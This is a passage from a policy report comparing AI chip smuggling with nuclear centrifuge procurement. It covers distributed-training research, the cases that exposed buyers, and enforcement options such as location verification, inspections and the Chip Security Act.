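Centrifuge parts have to match, but the output of complete centrifuges adds up wherever they are, as it does for chips. If two plants each produce 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, their owner has 30 kilograms, which is just as good for a weapon as 30 kilograms from one plant. Plants can also work in sequence, with one enriching natural uranium to the level of reactor fuel and another enriching it further.

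To combine the output of separate centrifuge plants, their owners have to move uranium between them, usually as a compound in heavy metal cylinders. Inspectors can weigh and seal the cylinders and compare the quantities leaving one plant with those arriving at another. Sites with AI chips combine their work by exchanging data over network links, so nothing has to be shipped between them. A company can even add rented chips in another country to its own without importing anything.

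In another respect, uranium is easier to pool than computing power. Two enrichment plants can work for months without contact, and their owner needs to combine the material only when making the weapon or passing it to the next stage. Chips training one model have to keep exchanging results throughout the training. If the sites weren't connected, each would end up with a different and weaker model.

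Much AI work needs little pooling, however. Servers can answer users' questions from ten buildings almost as easily as from one, because each question goes to a single server or a small group. Part of modern training can also be spread out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer uses the scored attempts to improve it. Separate machines can make the attempts, even if their copy of the model is a few updates old.

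*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article from the research group Epoch AI, describes how the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 groups of machines to produce attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The machines making the attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the model. For this kind of work, adding up the chips gives a nearly correct estimate of their combined capacity.

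### How separate sites can train one model

Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, is harder to divide. Each group of chips processes a different batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. All the groups then average their changes, update the model and start on the next batch. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, explains that the chips have to update each other several times a second. Links between cities are usually too slow for that, so developers have traditionally put all the chips in one building.

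Low-communication training lets the groups exchange updates only occasionally. The best-known version is *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind. Every group starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for a fixed number of steps, 500 in the main experiment. Each group then calculates how much each of its parameters has changed. The software averages these changes across groups, uses the result to update the shared copy, and sends the new copy to every group.

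Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.80. The movements are −0.10 and −0.20, which average −0.15, so the shared value becomes 0.85. DiLoCo adds momentum to this average, so each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Douillard and colleagues found that momentum worked much better than averaging alone.

With eight groups, their method communicated 500 times less than ordinary training on the same amount of data and had slightly lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error (15.02 against 15.30). But the largest model they tried had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model.

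In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested how the method behaves as models grow from 35 million to 10 billion parameters. They compared its prediction error with that of ordinary training on the same amount of text.

| Model size | Groups | Error compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 8 | 3.9 per cent higher |
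| 2.4 billion | 8 | 1.1 per cent higher |
| 10 billion | 4 | 0.29 per cent higher |
| 10 billion | 2 | 0.19 per cent lower |

The penalty rose with the number of groups and fell as the models got bigger. A few large holdings would therefore pool better than many small ones. Nobody knows whether the penalty keeps shrinking for models a hundred times larger, although the trend was steady across the sizes tested.

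These results roughly support the illustrative efficiency of 0.8. Under the relationship Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, a model must be about 12 per cent larger to remove a 1.1 per cent error penalty. They increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, so the total computing rises by about 26 per cent, which is equivalent to an efficiency of about 0.8 for eight groups. Epoch AI estimates a larger loss from the same study, with a move from one group to eight being like losing a third of the computing. At that rate, the nine surviving holdings in the earlier example would be worth about 6,000 chips in one place instead of 7,200. Neither estimate includes the time chips spend waiting for the network.

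Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth needed between sites to train a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1. To keep the chips calculating 95 per cent of the time, ordinary training needed about 324 gigabits a second, while exchanging updates every 100 steps needed about 34. Even 34 gigabits a second is far more than an ordinary office connection provides.

### What happens when a site drops out

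Ordinary training has a weakness much like that of a centrifuge with a missing part. Every group of chips must finish before any can continue, so the slowest chips set the pace, and one failure can stop the entire run. The total number of chips therefore overstates what such a system can do.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that removes much of this dependence. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to updates from groups that have processed more text, and carries on without the other groups. A group that drops out can rejoin later by copying the current model.

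Researchers tested the method by simulating the failures that 1.2 million chips would suffer if each broke down about once a year. Ordinary training that could use fewer chips after failures and more once chips recovered spent 58 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 88 per cent for the new method with eight groups. The resulting models scored about equally well. The experiment imposed the simulated failures on thousands of actual chips, so it is good evidence about the training method but weaker evidence about running a million chips.

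A separate experiment combined two generations of Google's AI chips. The slowest groups ran 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the researchers added further variation of 10 per cent. The chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time when the program waited for every group, and 100 per cent when it waited only briefly for the slower ones, with little change in the quality of the model. A buyer who collected several types of chip from different sellers could benefit from this method, although the test model was small, at 2 billion parameters.

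*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Douillard says that data centres can reach this speed with existing internet connections, and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over the same distances. But one company controlled all four sites and employed the method's inventors.

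### Covenant-72B and the distance to the frontier

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across several clusters from decentralised training, which a community does with contributed machines. They complain that policy discussions often confuse the two. Google's experiments are of the first kind. The largest published example of decentralised training is Covenant-72B, a language model with about 72 billion parameters.

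Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how software scored each contribution, rejected poor ones and rewarded participants through a blockchain. Each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, one of Nvidia's recent chips. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and an average of 16.9 contributed to each update, which implies an average of at least 135 chips at a time.

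The groups trained separately for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates over ordinary internet connections, so they were calculating about 94.5 per cent of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier project of this type, reached about 82 per cent with a model one seventh the size.

The finished model was about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2, but did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6 against 84.3. Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as much text, but researchers had learned a lot about choosing training text by the time of the Covenant run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

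A common rule of thumb estimates the computing used in training by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of words or word fragments in its training text, then by six. For Covenant-72B, which trained on about 1.1 trillion such fragments, this gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta used roughly 80 times as much for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI finds that the computing used for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so the largest runs of late 2026 may well be several times larger than Grok 4's.

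Decentralised projects have been growing even faster, by a factor of about 20 a year since 2020. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will reach the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips. It is fairly optimistic that slow connections will not stop them. This is less reassuring about a government or large company that already has chips at several sites, since it would face the same technical problems but would not have to gather chips from others.

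Some leading models have already been trained on more than one cluster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* names Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples. Pooling therefore works at or near the frontier. Pooling over slow connections with low-communication methods remains unproved at that scale, because companies as rich as Google can choose their sites and pay for fast links between them.

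Even companies with that freedom seem to prefer large sites. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but it expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

### What diverted chips could do together

The five American smuggling cases involve perhaps 20,000 chips, if the rough price of $50,000 each is right. Suppose they all reached one owner, performed like H100s and trained a single model for 90 days. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, and with a pooling efficiency of 0.8, they could supply about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be somewhat more than Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model and about a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. On the same assumptions, the 140,000 chips in the Center for a New American Security's median estimate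 for 2024 could supply about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 70 per cent of the Grok 4 figure.

These totals are upper limits more than forecasts, because the chips almost certainly have many owners. Pakistan's enrichment programme could bring all its purchases to one plant, but Chinese companies that bought smuggled servers presumably wanted them for their own products, and software cannot make competitors share. The Covenant run shows that strangers will contribute chips if someone pays them, but it had about 20 contributors at a time, each with a modest number of chips. A government could order companies to cooperate, though nothing in the smuggling cases suggests that China's has.

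The case records also give little reason to think that smugglers' customers need to pool chips. Most of the reported goods were complete servers, often ordered by the hundreds or thousands, which suggests that they were meant for data centres. The Blackwell rack that a company in Shanghai pledged as collateral was in a data centre. None of the charges against the smugglers describes a buyer who spread chips over several small sites and joined them by software. Buyers might pool chips if they lost shipments or lacked space, but so far the evidence that pooling works in research is much stronger than the evidence that any buyer of diverted chips relies on it.

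### A data centre has fixed proportions of its own

Chips need electricity, cooling, network switches and people who can keep them running. Within a single site, they need these in roughly fixed proportions, much as a centrifuge needs its parts. For example, 1,000 H100s fill 125 servers, which draw about 1.25 megawatts. If the building can supply only half a megawatt, its owner can run 50 servers, and the other 600 chips sit idle. Slow connections inside the building can also waste chips, because the chips at each site still have to exchange results constantly.

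The need for supporting equipment only partly weakens the contrast with centrifuges. A shortage of this equipment at one site leaves the others working, whereas a shortage of rotors affects every centrifuge a buyer wants to build. Most of the equipment is also ordinary industrial machinery that China can easily make or buy. Stopping the shipment of a cooling unit would therefore achieve very little, while a buyer who lost a shipment of rotors would probably struggle to replace them. Nvidia's refusal to service smuggled chips is a more serious problem for buyers, but Chinese repair companies have partly filled that gap.

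Efficiency also falls as a training run grows, even at a single site, because more chips have to move more data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology of the time, runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP could not be done efficiently within three months. That is 40 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Buyers of diverted chips are unlikely to reach this limit soon, but even in the best-equipped building, doubling the number of chips does not quite double the useful work.

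Kryś and colleagues think that distributed and decentralised training could make large projects harder to detect and shut down, but they argue that export controls remain relevant. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) raises the related problem that distributed training could weaken oversight based on cluster size. Neither concern makes a seized chip less of a loss to its buyer, because software can only pool the chips that arrive and reduce the waste when they are far apart.

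### How much is enough

A first nuclear weapon needs a fixed amount of material, which the International Atomic Energy Agency puts at roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Sastry and colleagues define a country's breakout time as the shortest time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which they say depends mainly on its enrichment capacity. A smaller plant takes longer, but the amount required does not rise in the meantime.

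Because the goal is fixed, a nuclear buyer can lose most of its centrifuges and still reach it. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Libya's 10,000 centrifuges could have made enough material for about ten weapons a year. If a shortage of one part had cut the plant to 1,000 machines, Libya could not have built a large arsenal, but it could still have made enough material for about one weapon a year, assuming it could run the machines properly.

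The amount of computing a company or government needs to keep up with the leading AI developers depends on how much those developers have. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together held about 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The world total was equivalent to between 12 and 16 million H100 chips, so those three companies had the equivalent of at least 2.4 million. The 140,000 chips in the median smuggling estimate would be less than 6 per cent of that. They could support a serious AI company, but not one with as much computing as the three leaders combined.

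The same stock of chips also falls behind each year. If leading training runs keep growing fivefold annually, chips that can supply a tenth of the computing for such a run today will supply a fiftieth in a year and a 250th in two. Training for longer can only partly make up for this. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods and may finish sooner.

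Delay therefore affects chip buyers differently from centrifuge buyers. Enriched uranium keeps practically all its value in storage, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a government whose centrifuges arrive two years late gets its bomb two years late. If a company's chips are delayed that long, rivals may already be replacing the same model, and the company cannot recover the lost time by using its chips harder. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November were losing value even though nobody had seized them.

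Old chips keep some value, however. Google's experiment with two generations in one training run suggests that older chips can still contribute alongside newer ones, and Douillard presents this as a way to extend their useful life. An owner with cheap electricity might keep them for many years. Better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Sastry and colleagues expect abilities that only a few rich developers have at first to spread slowly to others with fewer chips. The owner of an ageing stock of chips can therefore do more with it over time while falling further behind the leaders.

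How far the goals differ therefore depends on what a government fears. If it wants to preserve a lead in AI, it gains from every month that chips arrive late, and it can tolerate some smuggling as long as its own companies grow faster. If it fears that someone will train a model able to help design weapons, the computing needed is closer to a fixed amount, though that amount probably shrinks each year. In that case a modest number of diverted chips could matter even if their owner never came close to building the most advanced models. Nuclear goals are not purely fixed either, since Pakistan kept enriching uranium after its first bomb partly because India had bombs too.

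## What exposed the nuclear buyers and whether it works for chips

Informants and intelligence agencies supplied most of the known first clues in the nuclear cases. In most of the chip cases, officials have not said what alerted them. The table counts the years from a buyer's first known purchase until a government had reason to suspect the buyer. "At most" means the date of first suspicion is unknown, so the count runs to the first charges or press reports.

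| Case | Years to exposure | First known clue | Stopped | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's enrichment plant, from 1975 | About 1 | British officials learnt of an inverter order | 9,000 bellows, about 500 rotors | First inverters, 6,500 steel tubes, at least 57 tonnes of maraging steel |
| Aluminium tubes for Pakistan, 1985 | Before delivery | American warning, probably from intelligence | The tubes | Nothing known |
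| Karni's sales to Pakistan, 2003 | Under 1 | Anonymous informant | 66 switches, disabled before shipping | Three oscilloscopes |
| Business World, from 2014 | At most 5 | Unknown | Unknown | 38 exports (alleged) |
| Iran's purchases from Khan, from 1987 | About 2 | Report to the CIA | Nothing known | Drawings and parts for 500 centrifuges |
| Iran's orders through Sharif University, from about 1989 | At most 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
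| Libya's enrichment plant, from 1995 | About 5 | Intelligence on Khan | 2,208 casings and other parts | Machine tools, weapon design, 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride |
| Cheng's sales to Iran, from 2009 | At most 5 | Unknown | Unknown | 1,185 pressure transducers |
| Janford Realtor, from 2023 | At most 2 | Unknown | 50 H200s | 400 A100s (alleged) |
| Operation Gatekeeper, from 2024 | At most 1 | Unknown | Over $50 million in chips and cash | Unknown share of $160 million |
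| Super Micro, from 2024 | At most 2 | Unknown | Unknown | $510 million in servers (alleged) |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lui | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Over $300 million in servers (alleged) |
| Singapore fraud case | Unknown | Anonymous tip | Unknown | Servers sent to Malaysia, then unknown |
| Taiwan case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 74 servers (alleged) |
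| Megaspeed, from 2023 | About 1 | Commerce Department monitoring | Nvidia's own sales, from June 2025 | No diversion proved |

The chip buyers seem to have been exposed faster than the nuclear buyers, but the comparison is unfair because broad American controls on AI chips began only in October 2022. No chip case could yet have taken much more than four years to expose, while Mohammad Jawaid Aziz's company allegedly bought goods for Pakistan for about sixteen years. A chip network that lasted as long would not appear in this comparison until the late 2030s.

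### Informants and intelligence

An informant exposed Karni within months, and Western agencies recruited people inside Khan's network. Chip sellers face the same danger because they need help from people who earn little from the scheme. In the American cases, warehouse workers allegedly replaced labels and a logistics company packed servers into unmarked boxes. Any of them could have called the police, as someone in Singapore apparently did.

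Spying is harder to justify for chips than for nuclear networks. Khan's middlemen supplied several governments, so a source among them could reveal more than one weapons programme. A source inside one small chip company would probably learn little about other companies.

A bill before Congress, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who tell BIS about illegal chip exports and let them do so anonymously. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the bill copies a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of any penalty their information leads to and protects them from retaliation. The Senate has passed the chip bill, but it is not one of the three that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill.

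Rewards for informants suit the chip trade better than they would have suited the nuclear trade, since most chip sellers seem to work for money and their associates may too. But a share of a penalty is worth nothing if the company cannot pay, and a prosecutor described Hao Global, the company in Operation Gatekeeper, as having virtually no assets. Counting seized goods toward the reward would help. At the commission's rates, the $50 million in chips and cash from that operation would have earned an informant between $5 million and $15 million.

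Rahman points out that one country's programme cannot easily reach people who work for another state. A technician in a Chinese data centre would have to weigh the reward against the risk of prosecution at home.

### Reports from sellers

Nuclear suppliers sometimes noticed that an order was strange, but each company saw only its own orders. Emerson told the British government about a possible Pakistani order in 1980, and a Finnish manufacturer refused to write a new invoice that would have helped its frequency converter reach Iran.

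After Khan's network collapsed in 2004, the IAEA created a unit to analyse covert nuclear trade. Its staff asked companies, usually through their governments, to share suspicious enquiries, including ones they had turned down. A refused enquiry leaves no customs record, yet it can show which parts a programme still lacks. By comparing enquiries to several companies, analysts can also recognise a buyer using different names. The arrangement is voluntary, and the unit cannot stop a sale.

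Chip sellers have no comparable body. In July 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary placed an $804 million order with Aivres. By then, Super Micro's compliance staff had allegedly blocked Megaspeed, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it. A body that collected refusals could have warned Aivres before it accepted the order.

Instead, each seller runs its own know-your-customer checks to find out who a buyer is and whether the order makes sense. Under American rules, a seller that sees a warning sign, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business, must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid learning the answers.

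*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes stricter checks for risky orders. The seller would record the buyer's owners, directors, intended use and data-centre addresses, then search company filings for links to blacklisted organisations. Independent auditors could confirm that the seller had done this properly. But these checks work only before a sale and cannot show where the chips go afterwards.

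The law also limits how far down the supply chain a manufacturer has to check. Nvidia's chips reach customers through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. Foreign resellers are liable under American law, but BIS may need help from their governments to see their records.

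Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that Nvidia now requires customer lists from neoclouds, the newer firms that buy its chips and rent out computing power, before it allocates any chips. According to the report, Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. This second condition could be useful, because servers that sat in a warehouse for months were a warning sign in the Super Micro case. Nvidia has not published the requirements, and it has a commercial reason to want the lists when chips are scarce.

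Even a conscientious seller has to find the suspicious orders among many lawful ones. An order for 200 AI servers doesn't stand out the way an order for 200 triggered spark gaps does, since a hospital needs only a few spark gaps. The median estimate for 2024 is that 140,000 chips were smuggled, equal to only about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

But the largest suspicious orders, such as Megaspeed's, looked unusual. Sellers could start by checking new customers whose orders far exceed their known income. They would still miss many small orders, though each of those matters less.

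### Company and trade records

Public records, especially import manifests, exposed a network of Pakistani trading companies. Public records have also exposed suspicious chip buyers. Journalists made most of these discoveries, including the Blackwell rack in Shanghai and the two approved H200 buyers with empty offices.

A buyer's line of business can be a clue too. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Drug companies use AI, so the buyer's business would not have proved smuggling, but it gave the seller a reason to ask where the company planned to run so many chips.

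Trade records are probably less useful for chips than they were for Pakistan's purchases. The Pakistani manifests listed the importer, and the goods were often legal for it to import. A smuggled server may be shipped under a false description, like the "adapter modules" in Operation Gatekeeper, so a search for AI servers would not find it.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors trace the paperwork for a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data centre, comparing contracts and shipping documents with the receiving warehouse's records. Companies that certify sustainable crops already work this way. The method can show whether American companies are selling directly to forbidden customers, but the trail becomes much harder to follow once a foreign reseller owns the chips. Malaysian police had the same difficulty with the factory that made Libya's centrifuge parts, whose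 records stopped at Dubai.

Listing a company after it has been exposed has the same weakness in both trades, because a small chip broker such as Janford would be as easy to replace as Pakistan's suppliers were. The Wisconsin Project's advice to target individuals as well as companies would also suit the chip trade. Prosecutors connect Shuwei Shao to both the Super Micro orders and Megaspeed, a link that an investigator comparing only the companies could have missed.

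### Serial numbers and inspections

Traces of uranium connected Iran's centrifuge parts to Pakistan. Chips carry no such trace, but a modern AI chip has a serial number and a secret cryptographic key that can be used to verify its identity while it is running. An official who finds a chip in the wrong country could therefore trace it to a particular sale, whereas the uranium showed only where the centrifuge parts had been.

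Replicas can carry genuine serial numbers, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case. So Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works, look for signs of tampering, and compare the people they meet with a list the company sent in advance.

Inspectors also need to know which chips a company should have. BIS can consult licence applications and export filings, but these record what a company has received over time, not what it has now. The bureau already makes certain approved data centres keep inventories and report twice a year, and it could extend that duty to other buyers.

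BIS could also use random return requests, selecting chips by serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a tenth of a buyer's chips were missing, 30 random requests would include at least one missing chip about 96 per cent of the time. The burden on honest owners should be small, since data centres already remove and replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. But BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

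Video inspections cost less than visits but provide weaker evidence. The IAEA uses sealed cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits, and similar cameras could monitor servers.

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the sites that Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. Afterwards, the agency began to combine inspections with much wider information about each country. A chip inspector who visits only the buildings on an owner's list could similarly miss chips kept elsewhere.

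### How location verification works

Location verification uses the chip's secret key and the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip uses its key to produce an answer that no other chip could give, and the landmark measures how long the answer takes.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the message has to go there and back, the chip can be no farther away than

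distance = 200 kilometres × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip that is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur answers a landmark there in 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 kilometres of that landmark. An answer from Shanghai, roughly 3,700 kilometres away, would take at least 37 milliseconds. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is much weaker evidence that it is elsewhere, because busy networks also cause delays. Officials would have to follow up slow answers.

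*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that this method is far less precise than satellite navigation but harder to falsify. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimated accuracy of about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

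The method looks cheap compared with the sums in the smuggling cases. Avellar and Grunewald give estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, is more cautious. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and says supporters have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It still prefers location checks, backed by physical inspections, to the alternatives, because the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia has an obvious conflict because it would be checking its own customers.

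A chip can respond to a location check only when it is installed and connected. Location checks therefore cannot track chips while they move through ports and warehouses, which is when most of the alleged diversions happened. The checks would not have directly exposed the replicas in the Super Micro case, because real servers in a warehouse would not have responded either. A deadline for installing and registering servers would have made the lack of response suspicious.

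Older chips are another gap. Rahman notes that chips without suitable built-in software cannot gain these functions later, so the gap will last as long as those chips remain in use. It becomes less serious each year as newer chips make the older ones less valuable.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company is also creating a national security team. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software combines server data with measurements of delay and already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is roughly 1 per cent of the world's AI computing. Nvidia has not said when the requirement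 starts. It is also unclear whether the requirement would have applied to Company-1, the Super Micro customer that claimed to be buying servers for its own use.

The Chip Security Act would make such measures mandatory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Location verification would qualify, but so would regular audits of the buyer's site. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, whereas inspectors learn more from random or short-notice visits. The Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the rules.

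The bill is close to passing. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including it in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last the leaders needed. Even if Congress passes the package this month, the requirement might not take effect until the end of 2027.

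In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But the company has since made its own tracking software compulsory for some customers, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

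### Seizure in transit

Italian officials could search the BBC China because it was in an Italian port. Neither Resolution 1540 nor any treaty covers AI chips, so a government can stop a chip shipment only if its own law allows it.

The United States can seize chips before they leave the country, as it did with 50 of Janford's H200s. Among the transit countries, Taiwan and Malaysia seem the most likely to act, since Taiwan has already brought charges and Malaysia now requires permits. Singapore can act when someone breaks its own laws, for example by lying to a supplier. Hong Kong's government is unlikely to help because it says it enforces UN sanctions but not those of individual countries.

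Searching a ship at sea would be even harder, because American boarding agreements with Panama and Liberia cover weapons of mass destruction and related materials, not computers.

Officials also need to know which shipment to stop. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they considered high-risk. Agents did much the same with Karni's switches. Trackers work in transit, when the chips themselves send no signal, so they complement location verification well. But agents must already suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it.

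### How researchers rate the methods

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. A "high" rating means that even a well-funded buyer with links to a state would struggle to evade the check. A "low" rating means that a buyer with moderate resources could evade it alone.

| Method | Effectiveness | Experience so far | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Some | Low |
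| On-site inspections | High | Established | High |
| Remote video inspections | Medium | Some | Moderate |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Some | Moderate |
| Random return requests | High | None | Moderate |
| Location verification | High | None | Low |
| Stricter know-your-customer checks | Medium | Established | Low |
| Audits of those checks | Medium | Some | Low |
| Comparing use with line of business | Low | Some | Low |
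| Audits of computing sold by cloud companies | Medium | None | Moderate |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results. Two of the three highest-rated methods have never been used to enforce chip controls. The third, on-site inspection, failed in the Super Micro audit, so its high rating holds only if inspectors do more than count boxes. The ranking is still plausible, because the low-rated methods rely on documents that the buyer can supply.

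Avellar and Grunewald advise combining the methods by running location checks all the time, using video to follow up on anything odd, and sending inspectors to the most worrying sites.

Rahman considers a different problem, in which a developer hides AI training from a future international regulator by spreading it over many small sites. Rahman gives separate ratings for private developers and states.

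| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration rules that also count memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

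Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the two that involve the internet. The recommended measures work better when a developer uses more sites, because each site requires equipment purchases and people to install and maintain the equipment, any of whom could report the project. Spreading training over many sites also wastes computing, so the developer has to buy more chips, which are more likely to show up in a register. Counting memory in the registration rules would force a developer to run about five times as many sites to get an equally good model.

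Inspecting one site could also expose the wider project, since it may hold evidence about the others. Rahman suggests visiting suspected sites at the same time, because training can continue when one site drops out. The paper cites US and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities as a precedent.

Software that pools chips over long distances makes losing one site less damaging to the buyer, but it gives investigators more chances to find one. The smuggling cases provide little evidence on this, because the buyers seem to have wanted ordinary data centres. A large data centre needs fewer staff per chip than a small one, and its employees may not know how it obtained its servers.

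### Staff, privacy and Chinese production

Most of these methods would give BIS more work. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as so limited that stopping smuggling has been almost impossible. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, compared with the roughly $191 million Congress provided for 2024. Even the larger sum is less than the value of the servers allegedly sent to China in a few weeks of the Super Micro case, and it must also cover every other controlled product.

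Avellar and Grunewald agree that the request would not fill the gap and want private auditors to do much of the checking. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. Prosecutors allege that one of the Super Micro defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor, so BIS should probably choose the auditor, even if the exporter pays.

Tracking also worries some foreign customers and technology companies. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in one of its chips, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether built-in controls would damage trust in American technology.

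The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that companies would hold the location data and would tell the government only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This answers the fear that the government would receive a live feed of the data, but it may not reassure a foreign buyer who sees little difference between an American company and its government. Still, the location check reveals little about a customer's work, and far less than an on-site inspection would.

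Others doubt that location data would be worth collecting. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and that its location cannot show which. That is correct, so location verification would not have established who was using Megaspeed's chips. But it could have helped establish whether the chips were still in Southeast Asia, which investigators were still trying to find out more than two years after their inquiry began.

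A system can also be useful even if it is possible to break. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that chip controls should aim to make tampering visible, as the IAEA's seals do. A broken seal shows inspectors where to look, though it does not prove that anyone has taken uranium.

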